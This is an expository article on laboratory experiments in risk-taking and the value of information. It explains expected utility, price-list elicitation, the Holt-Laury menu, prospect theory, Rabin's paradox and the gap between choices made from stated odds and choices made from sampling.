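# How people depart from expected-value maximisation when they take risks and pay for information: evidence from laboratory experiments

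## Expected value, risk attitudes and the worth of information

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A person who maximises expected value always chooses the option with the highest average. By the same rule, a medical test or a second survey is worth buying only if it raises the average payoff of the decision by more than it costs. For decades economists and psychologists have offered people gambles and evidence in laboratories, usually for real money, and compared their choices with this standard. People depart from it in regular ways. Many accept a lower average payoff to avoid a risk. When evidence is for sale, some people buy more than is worth its cost, while others stop too early. It is harder to settle whether a given departure is a mistake, a matter of taste or a product of the experiment, partly because expected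 value is only one of several standards for a good choice.

### Expected value

A ticket that pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the ticket and a sure $10, keeps the ticket if the alternative is $9.99, and gives it up for $10.01.

No single flip pays $10, but over many flips the average winnings very probably settle close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* treats this long-run argument as one reason to choose by averages, and also lists its weaknesses. People choose a career or a spouse once or a few times, so a long run never arrives. Successive trials may also affect one another, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. Somebody who flips the coin only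 once can reasonably question whether the long-run average is relevant to their choice.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

The classic objection to the rule is older than any experiment. It comes from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, writing in Latin in 1738. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of that paper, imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. His remedy was to average the worth of the outcomes to the person, their utility, instead of the money. With outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

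expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility function u is concave, so its graph rises but flattens. With a square-root function, the coin-flip ticket has an expected utility of about 2.24, the average of √20 (about 4.47) and 0. A sure $5 has the same utility, so a person with this function would swap the ticket for anything above $5, although the ticket pays $10 on average. Preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher expected value is called risk aversion. A utility function that curves upwards produces risk seeking, and a straight line produces risk neutrality, so maximising expected value is a special case of expected-utility theory.

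Bernoulli applied his logarithmic utility function to a person's total wealth, not just the prize, which matters a good deal for small gambles. A person with this utility function and $100 values the ticket at $9.54. Someone with $10,000 values it at $9.995, half a cent below its expected value.

The same function can explain why people insure against larger losses. Bernoulli's merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and the cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximises expected value would not insure. Bernoulli calculated that a merchant with logarithmic utility should insure unless his other wealth exceeds about 5,043 rubles. He also found that an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles gains by selling the policy, so the sale can raise the expected utility of both.

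### Certainty equivalents and price lists

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. For the coin-flip ticket it was $5 with the square-root function and $9.54 for the person with $100 and logarithmic utility. A certainty equivalent below the expected value indicates risk aversion, and the gap is how much the person would pay to be rid of the risk.

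Experimenters cannot see a certainty equivalent directly, and one choice does not reveal it. Someone who takes $9 instead of the ticket has shown only that the ticket is worth no more than $9 to them. The usual solution is a price list, a table of choices between the gamble and rising sure sums:

| Row | Gamble | Sure sum | One person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 on heads, $0 on tails | $6 | gamble |
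| 2 | $20 on heads, $0 on tails | $7 | gamble |
| 3 | $20 on heads, $0 on tails | $8 | gamble |
| 4 | $20 on heads, $0 on tails | $9 | sure sum |
| 5 | $20 on heads, $0 on tails | $10 | sure sum |
| 6 | $20 on heads, $0 on tails | $11 | sure sum |

This person switches between $8 and $9, so their certainty equivalent lies between those amounts. In *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) said the format's main advantages are its transparency and simple incentives. They also noted that it yields only an interval and that the way an experimenter frames the table can shift the answers.

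A person who fills in such a table makes six decisions, and the experimenter normally pays for one of them, picked at random. Ohio State University explains why with an example. Suppose people choose between an apple and a left shoe, then between a banana and a right shoe. If they receive both choices, they may pick the shoes to get a pair, though neither shoe is any use alone. Similarly, a dozen risky investments together may be much safer than any one of them, so a cautious person who expects payment for all twelve answers may choose the risky option every time. When only one random decision is paid, a false answer changes the result only if that question is picked, and then the person gets the option they wanted less. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that this is essentially the only payment rule that makes honest answers the best ones, if the only assumption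 is that people never choose a dominated gamble.

People may not treat each row as a separate question, though. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018) offered some of their 571 online workers a single choice between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4, which has an expected value of $3.20. Only 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% of workers who faced the same choice as one row of a list. When the safer option was itself a gamble, a 50% chance of $3 against a 40% chance of $4, the list made no significant difference. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the list matters for the sure $3 because another row may be the one that pays, so choosing $3 no longer guarantees $3. People who reason this way treat the whole list, including the random draw, as one large gamble, and for them the assumption behind the proof can fail. Measured risk aversion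 therefore depends partly on the method, and Freeman and colleagues recommend adding a control group that makes just one choice.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

The odds of a gamble are fixed, but a decision-maker can often improve their chance of winning by gathering information before choosing. Suppose there are two urns. One has 60% black balls and the other 40%, and the rest are white. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, hides which one it is, and pays $20 for a correct guess. A blind guess is right half the time, so its expected value is $10, the same as the coin-flip ticket's.

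The person could instead draw one ball before guessing. The chance that the experimenter picked the mostly black urn and the person draws a black ball from it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance of the other urn and a black ball is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A black ball therefore makes the mostly black urn 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60% likely, and a white ball likewise makes the other urn 60% likely. Someone who guesses the urn that matches the colour is right 60% of the time and earns $12 on average, up from $10 without the draw, so the draw is worth $2 to a risk-neutral person. This rise in expected payoff from seeing evidence before deciding is the value of information. Economists call the ball a signal, which means a piece of imperfect evidence about which of several states is true. Seeing the urn's label would make the $20 certain, so no evidence can be worth more than $10 here.

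Evidence has value only if it can change what a person does. Suppose the experimenter picks the mostly black urn 70% of the time. Guessing that urn without seeing a ball is worth $14. Drawing a white ball lowers its probability from 70% to about 61%, but it is still the better guess. The person will name the same urn whatever the colour, so the draw is worth nothing, even though it carries information.

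Risk aversion hardly affects the price in the original example. A person with logarithmic utility and total wealth of $100 would pay at most about $2.01 for the draw. If more draws are on sale, a person who maximises expected value keeps buying only while further draws are expected to add more than they cost.

### Expected value, expected utility and consistency

It is easy to mistake a departure from expected value for an error in reasoning. Somebody who takes a sure $9 over a coin flip worth $10 on average departs from expected value and will earn less on average, but nothing about the choice suggests confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two. Both understand the odds. One cannot tolerate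 a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but will not risk going without.

A person's preferences can also make it reasonable to pay more for information than it adds to the expected payoff. Paying $3 for a draw worth $2 lowers the expected payoff from $10 to $9. But someone who needs $15 for the fare home has a good reason to pay the $3, because the draw raises their chance of getting that sum from 50% to 60%.

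Expected-utility theory allows such tastes but requires them to be consistent. Someone facing the workers' choices might prefer a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4, but a 40% chance of $4 to a 50% chance of $3. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires u($3) > 0.8 × u($4). The second requires 0.4 × u($4) > 0.5 × u($3), or 0.8 × u($4) > u($3). No utility function satisfies both. The second pair of gambles is the first with the chances of winning halved, and under the theory's independence axiom, halving them should not change the preference.

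Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must obey the axiom. Some think it is reasonable to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Critics reply that people who do so may make plans they later refuse to carry out, or turn down free information, which an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to do.

Minimal consistency requires only that a person never take a dominated choice, one that is worse than an available alternative whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose the person in the original urn task draws a black ball and then names the mostly white urn. That guess has a 40% chance of winning $20, while the other has a 60% chance of winning the same amount. The other guess is better for cautious people, gamblers and the traveller short of the fare. Price lists can reveal the same kind of failure. Someone who takes a sure $8 over a gamble in one row, then takes the same gamble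 over a sure $9 in the next, could swap the two answers and have the same gamble with $9 instead of $8. No taste can justify such choices if the person prefers more money to less. Taking $9 over the coin flip can reflect caution, but a dominated choice is an error that comes from misunderstanding the task, miscalculating or not paying attention.

### Why small stakes make expected value the yardstick

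Experimenters nonetheless judge most laboratory choices by expected value, mainly because the payments are small. Bernoulli had already remarked that expected value stays approximately right for trivial games, and the ticket worth $9.995 to a person with $10,000 shows how close the approximation is. Within expected-utility theory, a utility curve that bends noticeably over a lifetime's wealth is almost straight over $20.

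In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin turned this into an argument against the theory itself. He considered a person who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Refusal means that the next $11 are worth no more to this person than the last $10, so on average each dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 of each dollar lost. Because the curve flattens as wealth rises, the eleventh dollar above current wealth is worth at most 10/11 of the tenth dollar below it. The same reasoning applies again at every $21 step up in wealth. After fifty steps, when the person is only $1,050 richer, a dollar would be worth less than a hundredth of what it was at the start. Such a person would have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum whatever, which hardly anybody would do.

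The result holds even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Rabin concluded that caution over small sums has some other source, and proposed loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

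Defenders of expected utility can reply that, as in the square-root example, people attach utility to their winnings rather than to their total wealth. Strong caution over $20 then implies nothing absurd about large sums. But defenders who make this reply give up Bernoulli's central idea, that the worth of a gain depends on the wealth it is added to.

Expected value also has the practical advantage that an experimenter can calculate it from the design alone, without knowing a subject's tastes. Some experimenters try to remove the influence of tastes by paying in chances, so that, for example, a better decision earns a 10% chance of $100 and a worse one a 5% chance. Expected-utility theory implies that everyone values the first exactly twice as much as the second, whatever the shape of their utility function. Rabin objects that this method works only if subjects obey expected-utility theory,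 in which case they are already close to risk-neutral over sums this small and the method is unnecessary.

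## Choices between gambles whose odds are stated

When an experimenter states every prize and probability, participants don't have to estimate the odds or pay for information, so any departure from expected value must come from how they weigh the stated figures or from careless answers. Most people are cautious about ordinary gambles for money, and become more cautious as the stakes rise. Yet many of the same people pay more than the expected value for a small chance of a large prize, and take risks to avoid losses that they will probably suffer anyway.

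### The ten-row menu

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave students and business school staff a menu of ten choices between two gambles. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The prizes are the same in every row, but the chance of winning each option's higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | A minus B |
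|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 164¢ | 47.5¢ | 116.5¢ |
| 2 | 20% | 168¢ | 85¢ | 83¢ |
| 3 | 30% | 172¢ | 122.5¢ | 49.5¢ |
| 4 | 40% | 176¢ | 160¢ | 16¢ |
| 5 | 50% | 180¢ | 197.5¢ | −17.5¢ |
| 6 | 60% | 184¢ | 235¢ | −51¢ |
| 7 | 70% | 188¢ | 272.5¢ | −84.5¢ |
| 8 | 80% | 192¢ | 310¢ | −118¢ |
| 9 | 90% | 196¢ | 347.5¢ | −151.5¢ |
| 10 | 100% | 200¢ | 385¢ | −185¢ |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and B in the other six, so the number of times somebody chooses A measures their caution. A person with the square-root utility function from the earlier example chooses A six times. Someone with $10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility chooses it four times, like a risk-neutral person.

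At these stakes about two-thirds of the 212 participants chose A more than four times, and the average was 5.2. Their caution cost them little, since choosing A lowers the expected payoff by 17.5 cents in row 5 and by 51 cents in row 6. People might not have bothered to choose well with so little at stake, so Holt and Laury multiplied all the prizes by 20, and by 50 or 90 in a few expensive sessions. Participants had to give up their first-round winnings to play for the larger sums, and all of them agreed to.

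Larger stakes made people more cautious. The average number of safe choices rose to 6.0 at 20 times the original prizes, 6.8 at 50 times and 7.2 at 90 times. Only 19 people played at 50 times and 18 at 90 times, but the direction is clear. Of the 150 people who played for 20 times the prizes, 84 became more cautious and only 20 became less so. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 chose A in each of the first nine rows. In row 9 they turned down a 90% chance of $346.50 and a 10% chance of $9, giving up about $136 in expected winnings to avoid the risk of getting only $9.

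Holt and Laury also had people choose between gambles with large imaginary prizes. The averages were 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3 safe choices, about the same as for the small real prizes. People who imagined large stakes therefore underestimated how cautious they would be if the prizes were real.

The economist Glenn Harrison and colleagues criticised this design because everyone played for the large real prizes after a round with small ones. In their own experiment, people playing for prizes ten times as large made an average of 6.4 safe choices after a low-stakes round but 6.0 without one. In a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), Holt and Laury therefore had 168 new students each fill in the menu once. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average from 5.7 to 6.7 safe choices, while multiplying imaginary prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. So larger real prizes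 increased safe choices even without an earlier round, though the order of the rounds had exaggerated the effect in some sessions.

The rise also rules out some simple utility functions. With a power function, such as the square root, multiplying every prize by the same number leaves all choices unchanged. An exponential function that correctly predicts five safe choices at the original stakes predicts nine at 20 times the stakes, where people made six. Holt and Laury fitted a mixture of the two:

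U(x) = (1 − exp(−a × x^(1−r))) / a, with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029

With some randomness allowed in people's choices, the function reproduced the averages fairly closely for payoffs from a few dollars to several hundred. Here x is the money won in the experiment, excluding the person's other wealth.

### Long shots and probable losses

Risk aversion describes only some choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 25 graduate students compared gambles with sure sums in three one-hour sessions. Each student received a flat $25, and the prizes were imaginary. The computer displayed each gamble's expected value, so nobody had to calculate it. To find the gamble's certainty equivalent, it offered a series of sure sums, then a finer series around the point where the student switched between the gamble and the sure sum.

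The table gives the median certainty equivalents for gambles with one prize or one loss of $100 and otherwise nothing. The columns headed "formula" contain the values implied by the theory described below.

| Chance of the $100 | Expected gain or loss | Median for a gain | Formula | Median for a loss | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $10 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 | −$23.50 | −$25 |
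| 50% | $50 | $36 | $37 | −$42 | −$41 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $53 | −$63 | −$59 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $77 | −$84 | −$83 |

The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at nearly three times its expected value, but a 95% chance at $17 less than its expected value. Attitudes to risk reversed for losses. Students found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, so they would have paid more than the expected loss to avoid it, as Bernoulli's merchant does when he insures his cargo. They found a 95% chance of losing $100 only as bad as a sure loss of $84. A student with that valuation would take the gamble rather than accept a sure loss of $90, although the gamble loses $95 on average.

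Tversky and Kahneman described a "fourfold pattern" in which people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses but avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. The answers of 22 of the 25 students showed this pattern. For gains with a probability of at least 50%, 88% of choices were risk averse. For gains with a probability of 10% or less, 78% were risk seeking.

### Prospect theory

A utility function that is concave everywhere cannot produce this pattern, because it implies risk aversion for every gamble. Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain such choices, and the 1992 paper refined it. The theory changes expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and they multiply these values by decision weights that differ from the probabilities.

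Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value function for each student. With the median estimates it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before, in both directions. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion. For a probability p of a gain, the weight is:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

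The function for losses has the same form, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. Probability weighting means treating small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, an even chance 0.42, and a 95% chance 0.79.

The earlier coin-flip ticket pays $20 or nothing. The $20 prize has a value of 20^0.88 ≈ 13.96, and multiplying by the weight of an even chance gives 0.42 × 13.96 ≈ 5.87. The sure sum with the same value is 5.87^(1/0.88) ≈ $7.48, so the theory predicts that a typical person would sell the ticket for about $2.50 less than its expected value of $10. Most of that discount comes from the weight, because the ticket would be worth about $9.10 with the curved value function and ordinary probabilities.

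For a 5% chance of $100, the extra weight on the small probability has a larger effect than the curve of the value function, and the formula gives about $10, twice the expected value. The formula comes close to most of the medians in the table, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated its parameters from the same students' answers, so the match summarises the data and does not test the formula independently. A good fit also does not show whether people want to pay $10 for the gamble or have misjudged what it is worth.

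The weights also explain choices that are inconsistent with expected utility. Certainty is especially attractive because raising the chance of a gain from 95% to 100% adds 0.21 to its weight, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds less than 0.03. As shown earlier, no utility function could make someone prefer a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4 and also prefer a 40% chance of $4 to a 50% chance of $3. The 1992 estimates predict both preferences, since the sure $3 has a value of 2.63 and the 80% chance of $4 has 2.06, while the 40% chance of $4 has 1.25 and the 50% chance of $3 has 1.11.

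Professionals can also violate the independence axiom, under which changing a payment that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones share index. The bet paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most took the sure sum. In a second problem, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and were otherwise unchanged. Most now preferred the bet. In all, 53% of the managers chose the sure sum in the first problem and the bet in the second.

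Because the 1979 version of the theory adjusted each probability separately, it could predict that people would choose a dominated gamble. The 1992 version avoids this by applying the weighting function to the chance of winning a given sum or more. Each outcome's weight is the amount by which including it raises the function's value. The two versions give the same result for a gamble that offers a single gain or nothing.

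### How much more a loss counts

To measure loss aversion, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how large a possible gain they would need to accept an even chance of losing a given amount. The median student wanted $61 to risk $25, $202 to risk $100 and $280 to risk $150, or roughly twice the possible loss. The fitted formulas are less accurate here than in the table, since they imply that the median student would want about $274 to risk $100.

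A second comparison separates loss aversion from general caution. Students were indifferent between an even chance of losing $20 or gaining $50 and an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $112. They wanted a gain $62 larger to accept a loss $30 larger. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, so that neither gamble could lose money. The first now paid $50 or $120, and the second paid $20 or a sum for the student to name. The median answer was $149, so $29 more in the better outcome made up for $30 less in the worse one. The difference between the two answers is hard to explain with a theory based only on final sums.

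### Why people refuse small favourable bets

Rabin also attributed the refusal of small bets to loss aversion. He calculated that if someone has utility over total wealth and refuses, at every level of wealth, to risk $10 to win $11 on a coin flip, they must also refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip for any prize. People do take such risks, so either they would accept the small bet at some levels of wealth, or one of the theory's assumptions is wrong.

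The first way out of Rabin's paradox looks unlikely. According to *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017), James Cox and colleagues were the first to test the paradox's premise, in an experiment published in 2013. They offered 41 German students a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. A majority refused the gamble at each of six sums between €3,000 and €110,000. The experimenters could afford these sums because, under an arrangement with a casino, the students had only a small chance of receiving them.

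That leaves the assumptions. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, worked out the reply that people attach utility to income, meaning the amount they win or lose, and not to total wealth. Rabin's chain of steps then never starts, because every new gamble begins again from zero. Cox and Sadiraj gave an example of such a function:

v(y) = √(200 + y) − √200, for any win or loss y of up to $100

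Beyond a gain or loss of $100, the function continues as a straight line with the same slope as at that point. Someone with this function refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700, and of losing $20,000 or gaining about $34,600. Under the total-wealth version, a person with $290,000 who refuses the small bet at every level of wealth up to $300,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $160 billion.

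Cox and Sadiraj acknowledged a problem with the reply. If only income matters, a person who becomes rich will invest the same number of dollars in risky assets as before, which seems implausible. They therefore proposed a more general function in which wealth and income both matter but are not simply added together.

Part of the remaining dispute is about names. Cox and Sadiraj classed utility of income as expected utility because it obeys the independence axiom, whereas Bleichrodt and colleagues called it reference dependence and saw it as a break with the classical theory. Both sides agree that a theory can explain the refusal of small bets only if it treats a gain or loss as more than a change in total wealth.

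Another reply keeps total wealth but drops the independence axiom. If an even chance has a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476, a person with a linear utility function will refuse to risk $10 to win $11, and nothing absurd follows for larger bets. The 1992 estimate of 0.42 is below this threshold. But dropping the axiom does not by itself remove the difficulty. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general.

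Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether probability weighting explains why people refuse favourable bets. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, and 88% refused. They had already measured the probability to which each student would give a decision weight of one half if reference points did not matter, which averaged 63%. If weighting explained the refusals, students should have accepted the bet once the chance of winning rose to their own measured probability. But 74% still refused, even though the bet had an expected value of about €3.23 at the average probability.

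They also described one choice in two ways. In one version, students received an extra €11 and then chose whether to risk losing €10 or gaining €11. In the other, they received an extra €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a gamble on €0 or €21. In both versions, the choice was between ending up with €11 for certain and taking a gamble on €1 or €22, with the same odds. When the gamble included a loss, 78% refused it, compared with 62% when it did not.

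Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that the reference point causes the paradox and that probability weighting plays no part in it. The evidence for a reference point is good, since total-wealth theories predict no difference between the two descriptions. However, the wording changed the result by only 16 percentage points, and most students stayed cautious when there was nothing to lose. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggested that pessimistic weighting of gains explains some of this caution, and that some students may have treated the sure €10 as their reference point. Loss aversion thus accounts for much of the reluctance to take small bets, but probably not for all caution over small sums, such as that seen in the Holt-Laury menu, where nobody can lose money.

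### How well the patterns hold up

The evidence for the fourfold pattern and loss aversion extends beyond 25 students in California. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, with the sums adjusted to local currencies. The original results held for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. The choices were hypothetical, as in the original, so the replication is strong evidence that answers are similar across countries and decades, but weaker evidence of how people choose when large real sums are at stake.

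*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. On average, a loss counted about 1.96 times as much as an equal gain, slightly below the 1992 figure of 2.25. Estimates vary with the method. Bleichrodt and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about a single bet because earlier work had found that these bring out the most loss aversion.

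In *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026) published 4,486 decisions about bets on coloured balls, some with known odds and some without. They tested no theory, but 44 participants took part more than once, so the data may help to show how stable one person's choices are. One urn holds 30 balls, five of each colour, so a bet on one colour for 100 Czech crowns is worth 16.7 crowns on average. The 1992 formulas would put its certainty equivalent at about 19.6 crowns. People's offers are only a rough guide to what they thought a bet was worth, because those allowed to play paid what they had offered, which gave people a reason to offer less.

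### Differences between people

Participants varied widely around these averages. With small real prizes, 26% of Holt and Laury's participants made four safe choices, as a risk-neutral person would, while 8% made fewer and 17% made seven or more. Men made about half a safe choice fewer than women, but the difference disappeared at high stakes. In the first round, 28 of the 212 participants chose inconsistently, going back to A after choosing B. That number halved by the last round.

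Individual answers are also noisy. When Tversky and Kahneman's students priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55, where 1 would mean that the students kept their relative positions perfectly. Caution over likely gains was almost unrelated to caution over likely losses (the average correlation between the prices was 0.06), and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. Almost every student can still follow the fourfold pattern while differing from the others in how strongly they show each part of it.

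### What real payment changes

Tversky and Kahneman defended their flat fee by arguing that paying people according to their choices had made little difference in experiments with similar gambles, and that the main violations of expected utility appear either way. Holt and Laury's results support this for small sums, where participants made on average 5.7 safe choices with real prizes and 5.6 with imaginary ones. Kahneman and Tversky had also assumed in 1979 that people often know how they would act if the stakes were real, but with large sums Holt and Laury's participants did not. Prices for imaginary gambles on $100 or $400 therefore probably understate how cautious people would be with that much real money.

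Imaginary choices may also change who looks cautious. Taylor (2012), in *Risk Aversion and Information Acquisition Across Real and Hypothetical Settings*, used the Holt-Laury menu on a computer that recorded which probabilities and prizes each person looked at. Average caution, time spent and the amount of information looked up were about the same with real and imaginary payment. But people who did better on a short reasoning test were less risk averse than others only when the choices were imaginary. Taylor suggests that they treated the imaginary choices as puzzles with a correct answer, and gave the risk-neutral one. If so, experiments without real payment can overstate the link between caution and lower reasoning ability.

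## Learning the odds by sampling, when only time and attention are spent

People often have to make decisions without being told the odds. They can't look up the probability that their own hard drive will fail this month, so they decide whether to back it up largely from past experience. To study such decisions, experimenters hide gambles behind buttons on a screen. Each click draws one outcome at random from that button's gamble. Participants can click as often as they like for free, then choose which gamble to play once for money. The number of clicks measures how much evidence people gather when doing so takes only time and attention.

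### Choosing after free draws

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning the odds with 100 students in Haifa. Half read the prizes and probabilities. The others saw only two buttons and sampled from them until they felt confident enough to choose. Each student faced three of six pairs of gambles, so each percentage in the table comes from 25 people. The sums are in points worth 2 cents each.

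| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the higher, odds stated | Chose the higher, after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
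| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if samplers gave rare outcomes less weight than their probability. Most samplers took the 80% chance of 4 despite the 20% chance of nothing, and few chose the small chance of 32. Most of them also preferred a 10% chance of losing 32 to a sure loss of 3, while most people who had read the odds accepted the sure loss. The samplers therefore showed the reverse of the fourfold pattern. They chose the option with the higher expected value more often than the other group in two pairs and less often in four, so experience did not make them better at maximising expected value.

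### What seven draws leave out

The samplers stopped after a median of 15 draws, or about seven from each gamble. Each draw has a 90% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 10%, so:

chance of never seeing it in seven draws = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of the people who draw seven times from the 10% chance of 32 will see only zeros, and will think the sure 3 is better. Another 37% (7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶) will see the 32 exactly once. Their draws average about 4.6 points, which is more than the gamble's expected value of 3.2. The remaining 15% will see the prize at least twice. The samples are right on average across all these people, but the largest group doesn't know that the prize exists. The chance of missing the prize falls below 5% only after 29 draws. With a 2.5% chance of winning, seven draws miss the prize 84% of the time.

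In the experiment, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the prize of 32. If everyone had drawn exactly seven times, the expected number would have been 12. The actual number was probably higher in part because some people drew fewer times. Only one of the 19 people who saw the prize less often than its probability implied chose the gamble, compared with four of the other six.

### How much of the gap comes from missing outcomes

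Later experiments found a smaller difference. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), reanalysed 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling. Choices after sampling differed from choices with stated odds by an average of 9.7 percentage points in how often they went against the rare outcome, and by 13.4 points in how often they matched the 1992 prospect-theory formulas. Either figure is roughly a third of the gap in the 2004 experiment. The difference was 20.2 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure sum, but only about 7.5 when both options were gambles. This may be because samplers can miss a rare outcome in either gamble, so the two effects cancel out.

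Wulff and colleagues found that people failed to see at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials, and concluded that small, unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the gap. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) divided 265 students in Michigan into three groups. The first read the true odds of twelve pairs of gambles, and the second sampled from the gambles. Each member of the third read a description of what a partner in the second group had seen, so if the partner had drawn only zeros, the description gave zero as certain. The samplers' choices differed by 18 points from those of the first group, but by only 11 points from those of the third. Unrepresentative samples therefore account for about 7 of the 18 points, and the other 11 must have another cause.

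Wulff and colleagues listed other estimates of the remaining gap, from eleven comparisons in which experimenters had reduced or removed sampling error. These ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points. Some of the methods also changed the task, for instance by requiring 100 draws. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at choices where people happened to see nearly the true frequencies, a gap remained in five of the six pairs with enough data.

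Hertwig and colleagues suspected that people gave too much weight to their latest draws. The second half of each person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, against 59% for the first half. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided for themselves when to stop, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory can't easily explain that difference. People may stop when their latest draws make one gamble look good, so those draws agree with the choice. Stopping in this way cannot by itself reduce the weight people give to rare outcomes.

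Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. Klingebiel and Zhu offer a different explanation. A person who reads "10%" knows the probability exactly, while one who has made a few draws knows it only roughly. In two laboratory studies, they found that people who sampled took into account how confident their evidence allowed them to be. If this explanation is right, part of the gap between people who read the odds and people who sample them is a sensible reaction to weaker evidence and has little to do with rare events.

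### Why stopping early can make sense

Hertwig and Pleskac argued that small samples have an advantage because they make the options look more different than they are. Suppose two identical tickets each pay $20 on heads and nothing on tails. After one draw from each, the results differ by $20 half the time, so the average observed difference is $10, although the true difference is zero. With more draws, the difference between the tickets' average payoffs tends to shrink.

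In a simulation of 1,000 random pairs of gambles with prizes of up to 100 points, the expected values in a pair differed by 15.2 points on average. The sample averages differed by 23.1 points after two draws from each gamble and by 17.2 after ten. A person who always picked the gamble with the higher sample average would choose the better one about 60% of the time after one draw from each, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Going from ten draws to twenty raised this rate by only 2 percentage points.

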